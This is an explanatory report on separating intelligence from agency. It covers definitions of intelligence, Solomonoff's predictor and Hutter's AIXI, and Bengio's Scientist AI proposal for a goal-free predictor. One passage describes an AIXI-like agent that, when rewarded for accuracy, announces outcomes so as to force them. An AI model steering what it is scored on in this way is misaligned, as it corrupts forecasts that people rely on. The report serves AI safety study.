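# Intelligence without agency, and agency raised by money and power

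## What is meant by intelligence, agency and resources

Intelligence is, roughly, what allows a person, an animal or a machine to work things out. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals effectively. Most adults have a fair amount of both, so people seldom need to separate the two, and the usual definitions of intelligence give odd results only in unusual cases. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a dictator who gets what he wants from a whole country counts as a genius. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that, on this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is instead the ability to learn from experience, then a mind that understood everything and did nothing would count as intelligent, though many people would hesitate to call it that.

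### Three uses of one word

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from psychologists, dictionaries and AI researchers. Many concern learning: the psychologist Woodrow called intelligence the capacity to acquire capacity. Others concern results, such as the psychologist Robert Sternberg's description of "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants from life within one's own society. Some include both, such as Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", although a person can learn from an experience without profiting by it.

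The learning family of definitions has a fairly exact core, which is that a system is intelligent to the degree that it turns experience into compact models that predict or explain new cases. For example, recording the height of the tide every hour for a year produces 8,760 numbers. Someone who has noticed how the tide follows the moon and the sun can replace most of them with a short rule and some small corrections, and can also estimate next year's tides. Computer scientists call this compression, which means using the regularities in data to describe it in fewer bits. The corrections take fewer bits when the rule predicts better.

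This family is still ambiguous between acquiring a model and having one. Eric Drexler observes in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories, may show great expertise but learn nothing more.

The standard definition in the other family comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They arrived at it by looking for what ten psychologists' definitions had in common, and also expressed it as a formula. They argued that references to success or profit imply a goal, and that the emphasis on learning and adapting implies an environment the individual cannot fully know in advance. The goal-achievement sense therefore also includes learning,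 as one means of achieving goals.

The words "wide range" partly answer the dictator example, since a head of state alone in a foreign village has the same brain but no police to command. But money is useful in more places than political office is, and it helps people reach more goals in most of the places where people live, so the range of environments does not remove the difficulty on its own. Two definitions in the collection address it more directly. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which excludes physical strength and wealth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described it as the best use of limited resources, including time. By his definition, people should be compared with others who have the same means, and a ruler who squanders a country's wealth scores badly.

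Legg and Hutter wrote that an agent without any objective could perhaps be intelligent in an abstract sense, but that its intelligence would be unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence. This is true of a mind that never produces any output, but not of one that answers questions. Anyone can compare a forecaster's answers with what then happens, and the answers may be very useful to people who have goals of their own. Legg and Hutter could reply that accuracy is then the forecaster's goal. But accuracy is in the first place the goal of whoever scores the answers, and whether the forecaster itself has any preference about how things turn out is a separate question.

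Poole and Mackworth (2026) give a different argument for the action view in their lecture slides, *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*. They argue that a spectator cannot learn what actions do. In their made-up example, 2.8% of the whole population has hepatitis, but 9.8% of the vaccinated do, so an observer who only watched might conclude that the vaccine does harm. But nearly all the vaccinated live where hepatitis is endemic, and vaccinating people regardless of where they live would bring the rate down to 1.0%. Poole and Mackworth conclude that an agent needs to act in the world, with a real body. The statistical point is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because although somebody has to run the vaccine trial, the system that learns from the results need not be the one that ran it. A system that learns only from others' trials does lose the choice of which trials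 to run.

One could also try to combine both senses in one definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six definitions, from IQ tests to predictive ability, and ends by defining intelligence as accurate prediction combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Chen adds the second part because prediction alone doesn't explain how forecasts lead to behaviour and benefit. But this seems to make a dictator's power count as intelligence again, unless "ability to benefit" somehow excludes a person's means. A farmer who foresees a drought and can afford a well gains more than a neighbour who foresees it just as clearly but can't afford one. Chen takes the method for judging definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that scholars arguing over "probability" meant two different things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and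 that no broader concept covered both. Chen still wants one concept for intelligence, but Carnap's finding seems to me at least as good a reason to keep two.

Psychologists often use "intelligence" in a narrower sense than either of these. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, which he called g, explains this pattern. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the g factors from two different batteries correlate highly when the same people take both. Nobody has settled what causes the pattern, and g may be a real mental capacity that produces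 the scores or only a summary of them.

Raven's matrices are among the tests that track g most closely. The test-taker sees a sequence of shapes and chooses the one that comes next. As Legg and Hutter point out, the simplest pattern that explains the sequence gives the right answer, so doing well takes something close to compression. This makes g an adequate stand-in for the learning sense of intelligence in people. But an IQ score only places someone relative to other people, so it is of little use for a bacterium or a program.

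In this report, "intelligence" without a qualifier means intelligence in the learning sense. The goal-achievement sense already includes a good deal of agency, so comparing it with agency would partly mean comparing agency with itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) similarly uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as learning, planning and deducing, and explicitly excludes the broader notion of achieving objectives.

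### What agency consists of

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence, all of which come in degrees. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and choosing actions to bring them about. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which for a person depend on body, tools, money, permissions and helpers. The paper uses "intelligence" to mean acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it, which is close to the learning sense.

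Their example of missing affordances is locked-in syndrome, a paralysis that leaves the mind awake. Such a person may be very intelligent and yet, on their account, has no way of acting on the world. (Some patients do learn to communicate, so "no way" is an idealisation.)

Goal-directedness is harder to recognise in a machine, so it helps to define three terms. A predictor is a program that takes in data and returns probabilities for what it has not yet seen. A language model is a predictor for text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing until it assigns good probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes to get more of them.

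According to Bengio and colleagues, a language model that has only learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers typically give it goals afterwards, through training on instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Even without that training, if someone writes a goal into the model's input and acts on its output, the person and the model together form a system that pursues the goal.

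Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and a system can pass it easily. A classifier that only fits the data it has observed has no preference, but it gains one if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. By that standard, a spam filter that treats blocking a real email as worse than letting an advertisement through is slightly goal-directed, though this is much weaker than wanting something.

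Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one component is enough to remove agency. They give no formula, but the claim fits multiplication better than addition. A difference in intelligence has no effect on agency when affordances are zero, but may matter enormously when they are wide. Intelligence is therefore one input to agency, distinct from it but not independent of it. Each also increases the other over time, since clever people invent tools and earn money, and money buys schooling. We should therefore expect the two to be correlated across a population even though they are different things.

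If affordances count as part of agency, then "money raises agency" is nearly true by definition, because money widens the set of things a person can do, unless they cannot spend it. But many people use "agency" to mean initiative (starting things without outside prompting) or strength of will. Whether money raises either of those is a factual question, and it may well not, since a comfortable income could leave a person with less reason to start anything. Anyone who reports that agency rose therefore has to say which part rose.

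People have also disagreed for over a century about what intelligence includes. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, counts initiative as part of intelligence, while Cyril Burt wants to exclude the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry when measuring it. Burt's usage is more convenient here because it allows initiative to vary separately from intelligence.

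Resources are things such as money, time and computing power that can serve many goals, but that a person uses up or ties up by using them for one. They widen a person's affordances, but not every affordance is a resource. Permission to enter a building, for example, is an affordance that nobody uses up by walking in. Power is the range of outcomes someone could bring about, whatever they want. Authority is the kind of power that exists because other people accept someone's right to direct them, and it disappears when they stop. Drexler calls intelligence a resource, which is reasonable from the standpoint of someone who hires an engineer or runs a program. Hiring an engineer adds the engineer's intelligence to the employer's affordances but doesn't make the employer any better at learning.

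### Which goals, and whether there is experience

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed a related idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant agent might want to cure malaria, or to count grains of sand. Armstrong's wording of the thesis in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* is about "possible agents", so everything it covers already has a goal. The thesis therefore leaves open whether an intelligence could have no goals.

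The thesis also relies on a different sense of "intelligence". Armstrong thinks it would be better called "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", meaning skill in finding means to ends. Bostrom explained intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A commenter on *disentangling competence and intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found this sense too broad, because someone with a weak will may be bad at pursuing ends and still be highly intelligent. The commenter preferred to define intelligence as the ability to form well-calibrated beliefs from experience.

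The other debate is about consciousness. In *The intelligence-sentience orthogonality thesis*, also a LessWrong post, Ben Smith treats intelligence, agency, self-awareness and sentience (having experiences) as properties that occur together in humans but might not in other minds. A program that plays the strategy game StarCraft has plenty of agency inside the game, but no one takes that as a sign that it feels anything. A locked-in patient who cannot communicate has experiences but no agency.

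Smith is arguing against the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who claimed that general intelligence need not bring consciousness with it and considered an AI takeover extremely unlikely. As far as Smith can tell, Seth assumes without saying so that agency requires consciousness, and Smith offers the StarCraft program as a counter-example. If he is right, researchers can study whether intelligence and agency can exist separately without a theory of consciousness, which helps because there is no agreed theory.

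Smith admitted in the comments that he had not fully separated agency from intelligence. It seemed to him that exerting agency takes some intelligence, so all agents are intelligent, though not all intelligences are agentic, and he asked for counter-examples. Another commenter complained that the post had defined neither word, and favoured a view on which even a single cell has agency. The complaint has some merit. If intelligence is a component of agency, as in the breakdown by Bengio and colleagues, the first half of Smith's claim is true by definition, and the only open question is how little intelligence an agent needs. The second half is easier to challenge, because it requires an example of an intelligence without goals, or at least a convincing design for one.

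### Changing one thing at a time

The effects of intelligence and resources are hard to separate in ordinary life. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that people with a high g tend to have higher incomes, so better learners also have more resources on average, and their achievements could come from either. Cases in which one quantity changes while the others stay fixed, or nearly so, are more useful. For example, an injury may take away movement but leave reasoning intact, or a cash grant may reach some households and not other, similar ones. In practice, something else usually changes too (the grant may also relieve worry, for instance), so how much a case shows depends on the evidence about what stayed the same.

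One clear case is enough to show that two quantities do not always occur together, but not how often this happens. Failing to find such a case in nature would not show that none is possible, because natural selection works on what organisms do. A creature that understood its surroundings but never acted would leave no descendants, so intelligence without goals could be possible and still never have evolved. It therefore makes sense to begin with mathematics, where one can specify a predictor completely and then add goals to it.

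## An ideal predictor and the agent built from it

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that can learn any pattern a computer program could produce. Several decades later, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned it into an agent by adding rewards and actions. Both learn in the same way, so comparing them isolates what a goal adds. Neither can run on a real computer, but their definitions are short, and a biased coin can illustrate most of what they do.

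### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and someone wants to store the results of 1,000 tosses. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. A shorter record is possible because heads is so common, just as Morse code saves time by giving the letter E a single dot. The best code gives an outcome of probability p a length of −log₂ p bits. Heads then costs 0.152 bits and tails costs 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits a toss, or about 469 bits for the whole record. (Nobody can write down 0.152 of a bit, but practical codes get very close to this average by encoding many tosses together.)

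The length of the record depends on the probabilities the coder uses. A coder who assumes the coin is fair needs all 1,000 bits. One who overconfidently puts heads at 99% needs about 677, because each tail takes 6.6 bits. The true probability of 90% gives the shortest record on average.

Statisticians score forecasts with the same quantity, −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and call it log loss. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the losses on the individual steps add up to −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. With base-2 logarithms, the total loss is therefore the length in bits of the record that the forecasts make possible, so reducing the loss shortens the record.

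So far the coder has assumed a fixed bias for the coin, but a learner has to estimate the bias from the tosses. One simple method adds an imaginary head and an imaginary tail to the count, so it gives heads a probability of 50% before the first toss and 10/12 after nine heads and a tail. This learner needs about 474 bits to encode a record of 900 heads and 100 tails, only about five more than if it had known the bias in advance.

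### Solomonoff's predictor

The method of imaginary tosses is good for coins but useless for most other patterns. If the results strictly alternated between heads and tails, it would stay close to 50% for ever. Solomonoff's solution was to consider every pattern that a program could produce. For a sequence of ones and zeros, the procedure is:

1. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and consider every program for it.
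2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight.
3. Strike out the programs whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the weight of all the remaining programs. The result is the probability of a 1.
5. When the next bit arrives, go back to step 3.

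For example, suppose the data is 010101 and only two programs fit. One is ten bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is fourteen bits long and prints 010101 followed by only ones. The shorter program has sixteen times the weight, so the predictor assigns a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits and the longer one gets all the weight. In reality infinitely many programs fit any data, but the arithmetic is the same.

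Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an equivalent description. Feed the universal computer a program made of fair coin flips. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over the programs p whose output begins with x.

No short program prints the biased coin's exact tosses, but a short program can compute probabilities for them. Sterkenburg shows that mixing programs of roughly this kind leads to the same class of predictors. The predictor now multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to the latest result, instead of striking programs out. Each head multiplies the weight of a "90% heads" program, relative to a "fair coin" program, by 1.8, and each tail multiplies it by 0.2. After nine heads and one tail, this relative weight has grown by a factor of about 40. Solomonoff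 tried his method on a coin-like sequence in 1964, as one of three test problems, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020).

The mixture's total loss exceeds any program's loss by at most that program's length in bits. To prove this, write the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence as a sum, in which each term is a program's weight times the probability that program gives to the sequence. The sum can't be smaller than any one of its terms. Taking −log₂ of both sides, the mixture's loss is at most the program's loss plus −log₂ of its weight, which is the program's length. So if a 100-bit program describes the coin, the predictor's total loss is never more than 100 bits above that of someone who knew the coin from the start, however many tosses there are.

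Hutter states a related bound in terms of the probabilities themselves. The expected squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over the whole infinite future, total at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ), give or take a constant. Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. For a 100-bit coin the total is about 35, so on average the predictor will be off by ten percentage points or more on at most about 3,500 tosses. The bound doesn't determine when those errors will come. The only assumption is that some program could compute the true probabilities.

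No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. Sterkenburg gives a simple proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some program could eventually learn every computable pattern. We could then build a sequence by running the program and, at each step, choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of 50% or less. This sequence follows a computable pattern, but the program never predicts it better than chance, so it never learns the pattern. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this contradiction only because it isn't a program. People can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer, although they never know how close they are. Sterkenburg points out that any fixed rule for when to stop and give a forecast turns the approximation into an ordinary program, so the proof applies to it too.

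Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, and a poor enough choice can make the error bound arbitrarily large, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that other methods may do better on short sequences, and recommends giving the predictor prior knowledge to remedy this.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. The guarantee needs every program to have some weight, but other positive weights would also give a guarantee, with different constants. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks Solomonoff proved that simple theories are more likely to be true. It doesn't affect the equivalence between prediction and compression, which holds for any predictor.

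No step of the procedure ranks outcomes by desirability. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes the predictor as a universal, though incomputable, solution to all passive prediction problems, where "passive" means that the forecasts don't affect the data. In the learning sense of intelligence, it is hard to imagine anything more intelligent than this predictor, at least if computing time is unlimited.

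### Adding reward and choice

A bettor can use the same probabilities to make money. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, connected betting with code lengths in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). If a bookmaker offers even odds on the biased coin, a winning stake comes back doubled. On each toss, the bettor splits all her money in proportion to the probabilities, with 90% on heads and 10% on tails. Heads multiplies her money by 1.8, and tails multiplies it by 0.2. In the long run, she gains on average 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 doublings a toss.

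This is exactly 1 − 0.469, so the bettor doubles her money once for every bit a predictor would save. After nine heads and one tail, she has about 40 times what she started with, the same factor by which the "90% heads" program gained on the "fair coin" program.

But people who agree on the coin's probabilities can bet differently because they want different things. A bettor who wanted the highest average winnings would stake everything on heads every time. Her money would grow by an average factor of 1.8 a toss instead of 1.64, but a single tail would ruin her, and she would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten tosses. Someone who wanted to get rid of the money could stake it all on tails.

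None of these bets affects the coin. For this kind of problem, Hutter assigns a loss to each combination of choice and outcome, and proves that the universal predictor's average loss approaches that of someone who knew the true probabilities. For example, a person who knows the coin's probabilities and always guesses heads will make about 100,000 mistakes in a million tosses. If the coin takes 100 bits to describe, a guesser using Solomonoff's predictor should expect at most about 5,400 more.

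Things change when actions influence what happens next. In Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent that handles this case, AIXI, combines Solomonoff's induction with decision theory, which deals with how to choose when the odds are known. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives an input xₖ, which includes a number rₖ, the reward. It chooses its action by this equation, slightly simplified here:

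aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions up to cycle m, would produce the inputs received so far followed by the imagined future ones. "Arg max" means "the action that gives the highest value". Read from right to left, the formula describes an agent that predicts what would follow from each course of action, adds up the rewards, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

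| Part of the equation | What it does | In Solomonoff's predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Weights each program by its length | Yes |
| Σ(q) | Adds up the programs that fit | Yes, but the programs now take actions as input |
| Σ(xₖ) … Σ(xₘ) | Averages over what might happen | No, though it uses only predicted probabilities |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | Makes some futures better than others | No |
| max | Selects actions, now and later | No |
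| m | Sets how far ahead rewards count | No |

Rewards are part of the input, so the predictive part of AIXI forecasts them like any other input. Only the bracketed sum of rewards makes a high reward preferable to a low one. If a designer put a minus sign in front of the bracket, the agent would make the same predictions from the same history but choose the actions it expected to bring the least reward. If the designer removed the bracket and the maximisation, the remaining predictor could forecast the results of any proposed course of action without recommending one.

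An agent that can influence the world loses one of the guarantees of passive prediction. Hutter notes that its predictions still converge on the truth along the actual history, by much the same proof as before. But no agent can have a bound on its losses like the one for passive prediction. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors it can't tell apart, and one leads to a room with no way out. If it picks that door, it loses everything it could have gained later. The coin bettor already had a goal and still had the guarantee, so the guarantee is lost because the agent can make irreversible mistakes.

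An agent also needs more from its designer than a predictor does. A predictor can start by considering all possible programs. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) argues that a similarly "universal goal" for an agent is absurd, because any course of action that served some goals would harm others. In the coin example, every goal that heads would serve has an opposite that tails would serve, so averaging over all goals gives no reason to do anything. So however much the predictor learns about the world, someone still has to specify a reward before it becomes an agent.

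### How two measures would score the predictor

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula that measures how well an agent does across all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and is at most 1. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple environments. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. AIXI has the highest possible score, because the formula derives from the same mathematics as AIXI.

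A pure predictor has no score until somebody decides how to treat its forecasts as actions. In some environments this is easy. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With two of the 90% coins, the predictor would learn that two heads is the most likely result. Guessing two heads every time would win 81% of the rounds, which is the best any player could do.

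In another of their examples, an agent at a playground can rest for a small reward, or climb a slide for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. Over two turns, climbing yields about five times as much reward as resting. With enough data, an ideal predictor would forecast both totals correctly, but it has no mechanism for choosing to climb. If its outputs were wired arbitrarily to "climb" and "rest", its reward would depend on that wiring. Its overall score would therefore probably be far below AIXI's, even though the two learn equally well from the same data.

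Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent action can fail. In their example, a stranger points to $10 notes one at a time, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note each time the player says "Yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "Yes", but this time the stranger shoots him. A dim player who had missed the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the more intelligent answer, because the player could reasonably expect it to succeed. So even in the goal-achievement sense of intelligence, they judge an action partly by the quality of the prediction behind it.

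They also discuss a test that suits a predictor much better. In the C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, and a question's difficulty depends on the complexity of the simplest rule that fits. The ideal predictor should do extremely well on it. Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test is passive, and that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". They may well be right about success, but their objection doesn't rule out that a spectator can have insight.

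The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. On this view, skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by building in the answer or supplying unlimited practice.

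A program with "90% heads" written into it needs 469 bits for the 1,000 coin tosses, and the learner with imaginary tosses needs 474, so the fixed program is slightly more skilful. But if someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 20% of the time, the fixed program needs about 2,688 bits and the learner about 727. The learner would score higher on Chollet's measure because it starts with less built-in knowledge and gets more from its experience.

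Chollet's definition requires scored tasks, but forecasting can be the task, so a pure predictor needs no actions beyond its answers. Solomonoff's predictor would presumably rate very highly on Chollet's measure, because its error bound limits how much experience it wastes. The rating would be less clear if the chosen universal computer already encoded useful knowledge, which Chollet would count among the priors. On Legg and Hutter's measure, the predictor's score would be ill-defined or poor.

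### Whether intelligence without an objective would show

Legg and Hutter (2006) claim in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that intelligence without an objective "would have no observable consequences". The predictor offers a way to test this. Suppose an examiner gives the same 1,000 tosses to two machines and asks each for a probability before every toss. One always answers 50%, and the other learns. The first ends with a loss of 1,000 bits and the second with about 474. The examiner can easily observe this difference without assuming that either machine wants anything.

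Researchers already use tests like this. Legg and Hutter's 2007 survey includes Matt Mahoney's proposal to replace conversation tests with text compression. At the time, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people managed about 1 because of their knowledge of the world. Language models have since done considerably better.

Even in Legg and Hutter's framework, the goal is largely outside the agent. They define an agent as a rule that turns a history into an action, with no restriction on what happens inside it. The rewards come from the environment. Their 2006 paper says that reward is strictly speaking an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the most accurate picture would have a separate "goal system" to interpret it. So their measure shows how well an agent's behaviour satisfies some scoring rule, but not whether the agent has that rule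 as a goal. If an outside scoring rule is enough for AIXI, it should be enough for a predictor too.

Hutter's wording lends some support to the reply that accuracy is the predictor's goal. He writes of prediction that "The goal is to minimize the expected loss", and says that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some utility function. But so many things can be described as maximising or minimising a quantity that the description shows very little about whether something is an agent. A ball rolling into a valley minimises its height, and it would be odd to call the ball an agent for that reason.

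The important distinction is between being selected for an outcome and acting to bring it about. A mountain hare's winter coat is white because white hares survived more often. The coat reduces the hare's risk of being eaten, but if the snow melts early, it stays white and increases that risk. A hare running from a fox, by contrast, changes direction as the fox does, adjusting its path to whatever would help it escape.

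Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but announcing "heads, 100%" switches on a magnet under the table that makes it land heads. Solomonoff's predictor would learn the 90% rate from the tosses and keep announcing something close to it, losing 0.469 bits a toss. An AIXI-like agent rewarded for accuracy would, once it had worked out what the magnet did, announce 100% every time and reduce its loss to zero. Both have low error, but only the agent chooses its announcements for their effect on the coin.

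The ideal predictor gives less weight to programs that forecast badly. This is selection for accuracy, like the selection that produced the hare's coat, and none of the programs does anything to keep its weight. Developers adjust a real predictor until its errors on the training data are small, but the definition of the task doesn't guarantee that the result works like Solomonoff's formula. If the forecasts influenced the data during training, the process could favour forecasts that made the data easier to predict. People would have to examine a particular machine to find out whether it does this.

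The scoring rule also matters. Under ordinary log loss, the best forecast for the coin is the true 90%. If the examiner counts the loss on tails twice, the best forecast falls to about 82%. The weighted classifier that Bengio and colleagues describe is a case of the same kind. A forecast made under a weighted rule mixes a belief about the coin with a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Ordinary log loss leaves out that judgement, so it is better suited to a predictor meant to have no preferences about the outcome.

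### Deciding what is worth predicting

Another objection to identifying intelligence with prediction is that compression treats all detail alike. Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, argue that compression doesn't determine what counts as a relevant signal or an acceptable error. Engineers who compress music throw away sounds that listeners can't hear. They can do this because they know what the recording is for, and the recording doesn't contain that information.

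A frog beside a pond is in the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minute of its visual input contains a million bits about ripples and leaves, and 20 bits about where a fly is. Improving its model of the ripples and leaves by 1% saves 10,000 bits, whereas locating the fly perfectly saves 20. A frog that learned whatever compressed its input best would learn to predict the ripples instead of finding flies, and it would starve. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that a wrong model can be optimal for an agent if the errors don't affect its reward.

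This has little force against Solomonoff's predictor, which has unlimited computing time and would eventually model the ripples and the fly. Anything with a finite brain or limited computing time has to leave things out, so Boer and Sileno are right that a theory of intelligence for such systems must include some account of relevance. They draw on the economist Ronald Heiner, who argued that when a problem is much too hard for someone, following simple rules often works better than looking for the best solution. The rules limit what the person has to pay attention to.

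The people who use a system can determine what is relevant, even if the system has no goals of its own. A biologist who asks a finite predictor where the fly will be in one second specifies which 20 bits matter. Nobody asks a frog questions, so its needs have to determine what matters. The objection therefore shows that an independent creature needs something like goals to direct its learning, and that a predictor without goals depends on people to direct it.

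Boer and Sileno add that compression accounts for learning from examples but not for learning from other people through argument, instructions and a shared vocabulary. Solomonoff's predictor could model all of these if they appeared in its data, because it can model anything computable. But it couldn't start an argument or ask for an explanation, so it would learn only from what its data happened to include.

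Weinbaum and Veitas go further and say that general intelligence begins with working out what the problem is, before there is one to solve. They are criticizing the goal-achievement definition, which takes an agent's goals as given, but the criticism applies equally to the predictor. AIXI's reward comes from outside, as do the predictor's data and questions. Neither formula describes what a scientist does in noticing that an odd result is worth investigating.

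## Scientist AI: a plan to build understanding without goals

Solomonoff's predictor needs unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show that an intelligence without goals can be built. The most detailed plan for building one is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025, in the same paper that divides agency into goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence. Their machine would be highly intelligent, with no goal-directedness and very few affordances. Bengio, the lead author, won the Turing Award for helping to develop the neural networks behind today's AI. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system.

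### Earlier versions of the idea

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which is much better than a person at planning routes but leaves the driving to the user.

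Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Google Maps works well largely because people already know what they want from a route and understand what following it involves. A plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, and a program that summarises the plan needs a good model of what people care about to choose well which ones to mention. This difficulty is serious for a program that proposes plans but less so for one that only answers specific questions, because the user decides which consequences matter, although a user may forget to ask about an important one.

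Philosophers have used the word "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that earlier work on oracles tried to contain an already fully formed superintelligence. They would rather train the system so that it is unlikely to develop any preferences.

Drexler doubts that advanced AI has to be a single being. His *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* describes today's AI as a pool of resources, in which some models solve geometry problems and others design proteins. Developers can copy each model millions of times, combine it with others, and update it with data from everywhere. People learn and act at the same time, but AI developers usually train and test a model before they deploy it, so they can control what it learns. Drexler accepts that powerful AI agents are possible, but thinks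 they would add surprisingly little, because other ways of organising the same resources would be equally capable and easier to manage.

Human organisations already divide up the parts of agency. A company, as a legal entity, has a purpose and can sign contracts, but it can't think. Its directors do the planning, and its employees give them much of the knowledge they need and carry out the plans. The directors also have goals of their own, so companies have rules about conflicts of interest. But someone can plan for a goal without having it, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. It is less clear whether developers could build a powerful planner with no goals of its own, since the training that makes it good at planning might also give it goals.

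### Theories first, answers second

Scientist AI is named after an idealised scientist, who first works out how the world operates and then answers questions from that understanding. The system has two corresponding parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each one a set of statements about what causes what. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses these theories to give the probability that the answer is true.

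The world model weighs theories much as Solomonoff's predictor weighs programs, favouring those that are short and give the observed data a high probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several patients on a hospital ward fall ill. The theory that the water is the cause is 20 bits long and gives the observed pattern of cases a probability of 1/8. The theory that a batch of a drug is the cause is 22 bits long and gives the pattern a probability of 1/2. The drug theory's two extra bits divide its weight by four, but its better fit multiplies it by four, so the two theories have equal weight. If the water theory implies a 10% chance that withdrawing the drug will end the outbreak, and the drug theory implies 90%, the inference machine should give the average, 50%.

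Ordinary training methods often produce a network that relies on only one of several equally good explanations. Its estimate here might be 10% or 90%, with no indication of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem because a system that warns people about dangerous actions shouldn't leave out a plausible theory on which an action is dangerous.

No computer can check every theory, so both parts would have to be neural networks that approximate the right answers. For the world model, the plan relies on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to produce objects with a probability proportional to some score. A theory's score would be its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. The training method needs only the scores of the theories it tries, so it doesn't have to add up the scores of every possible theory.

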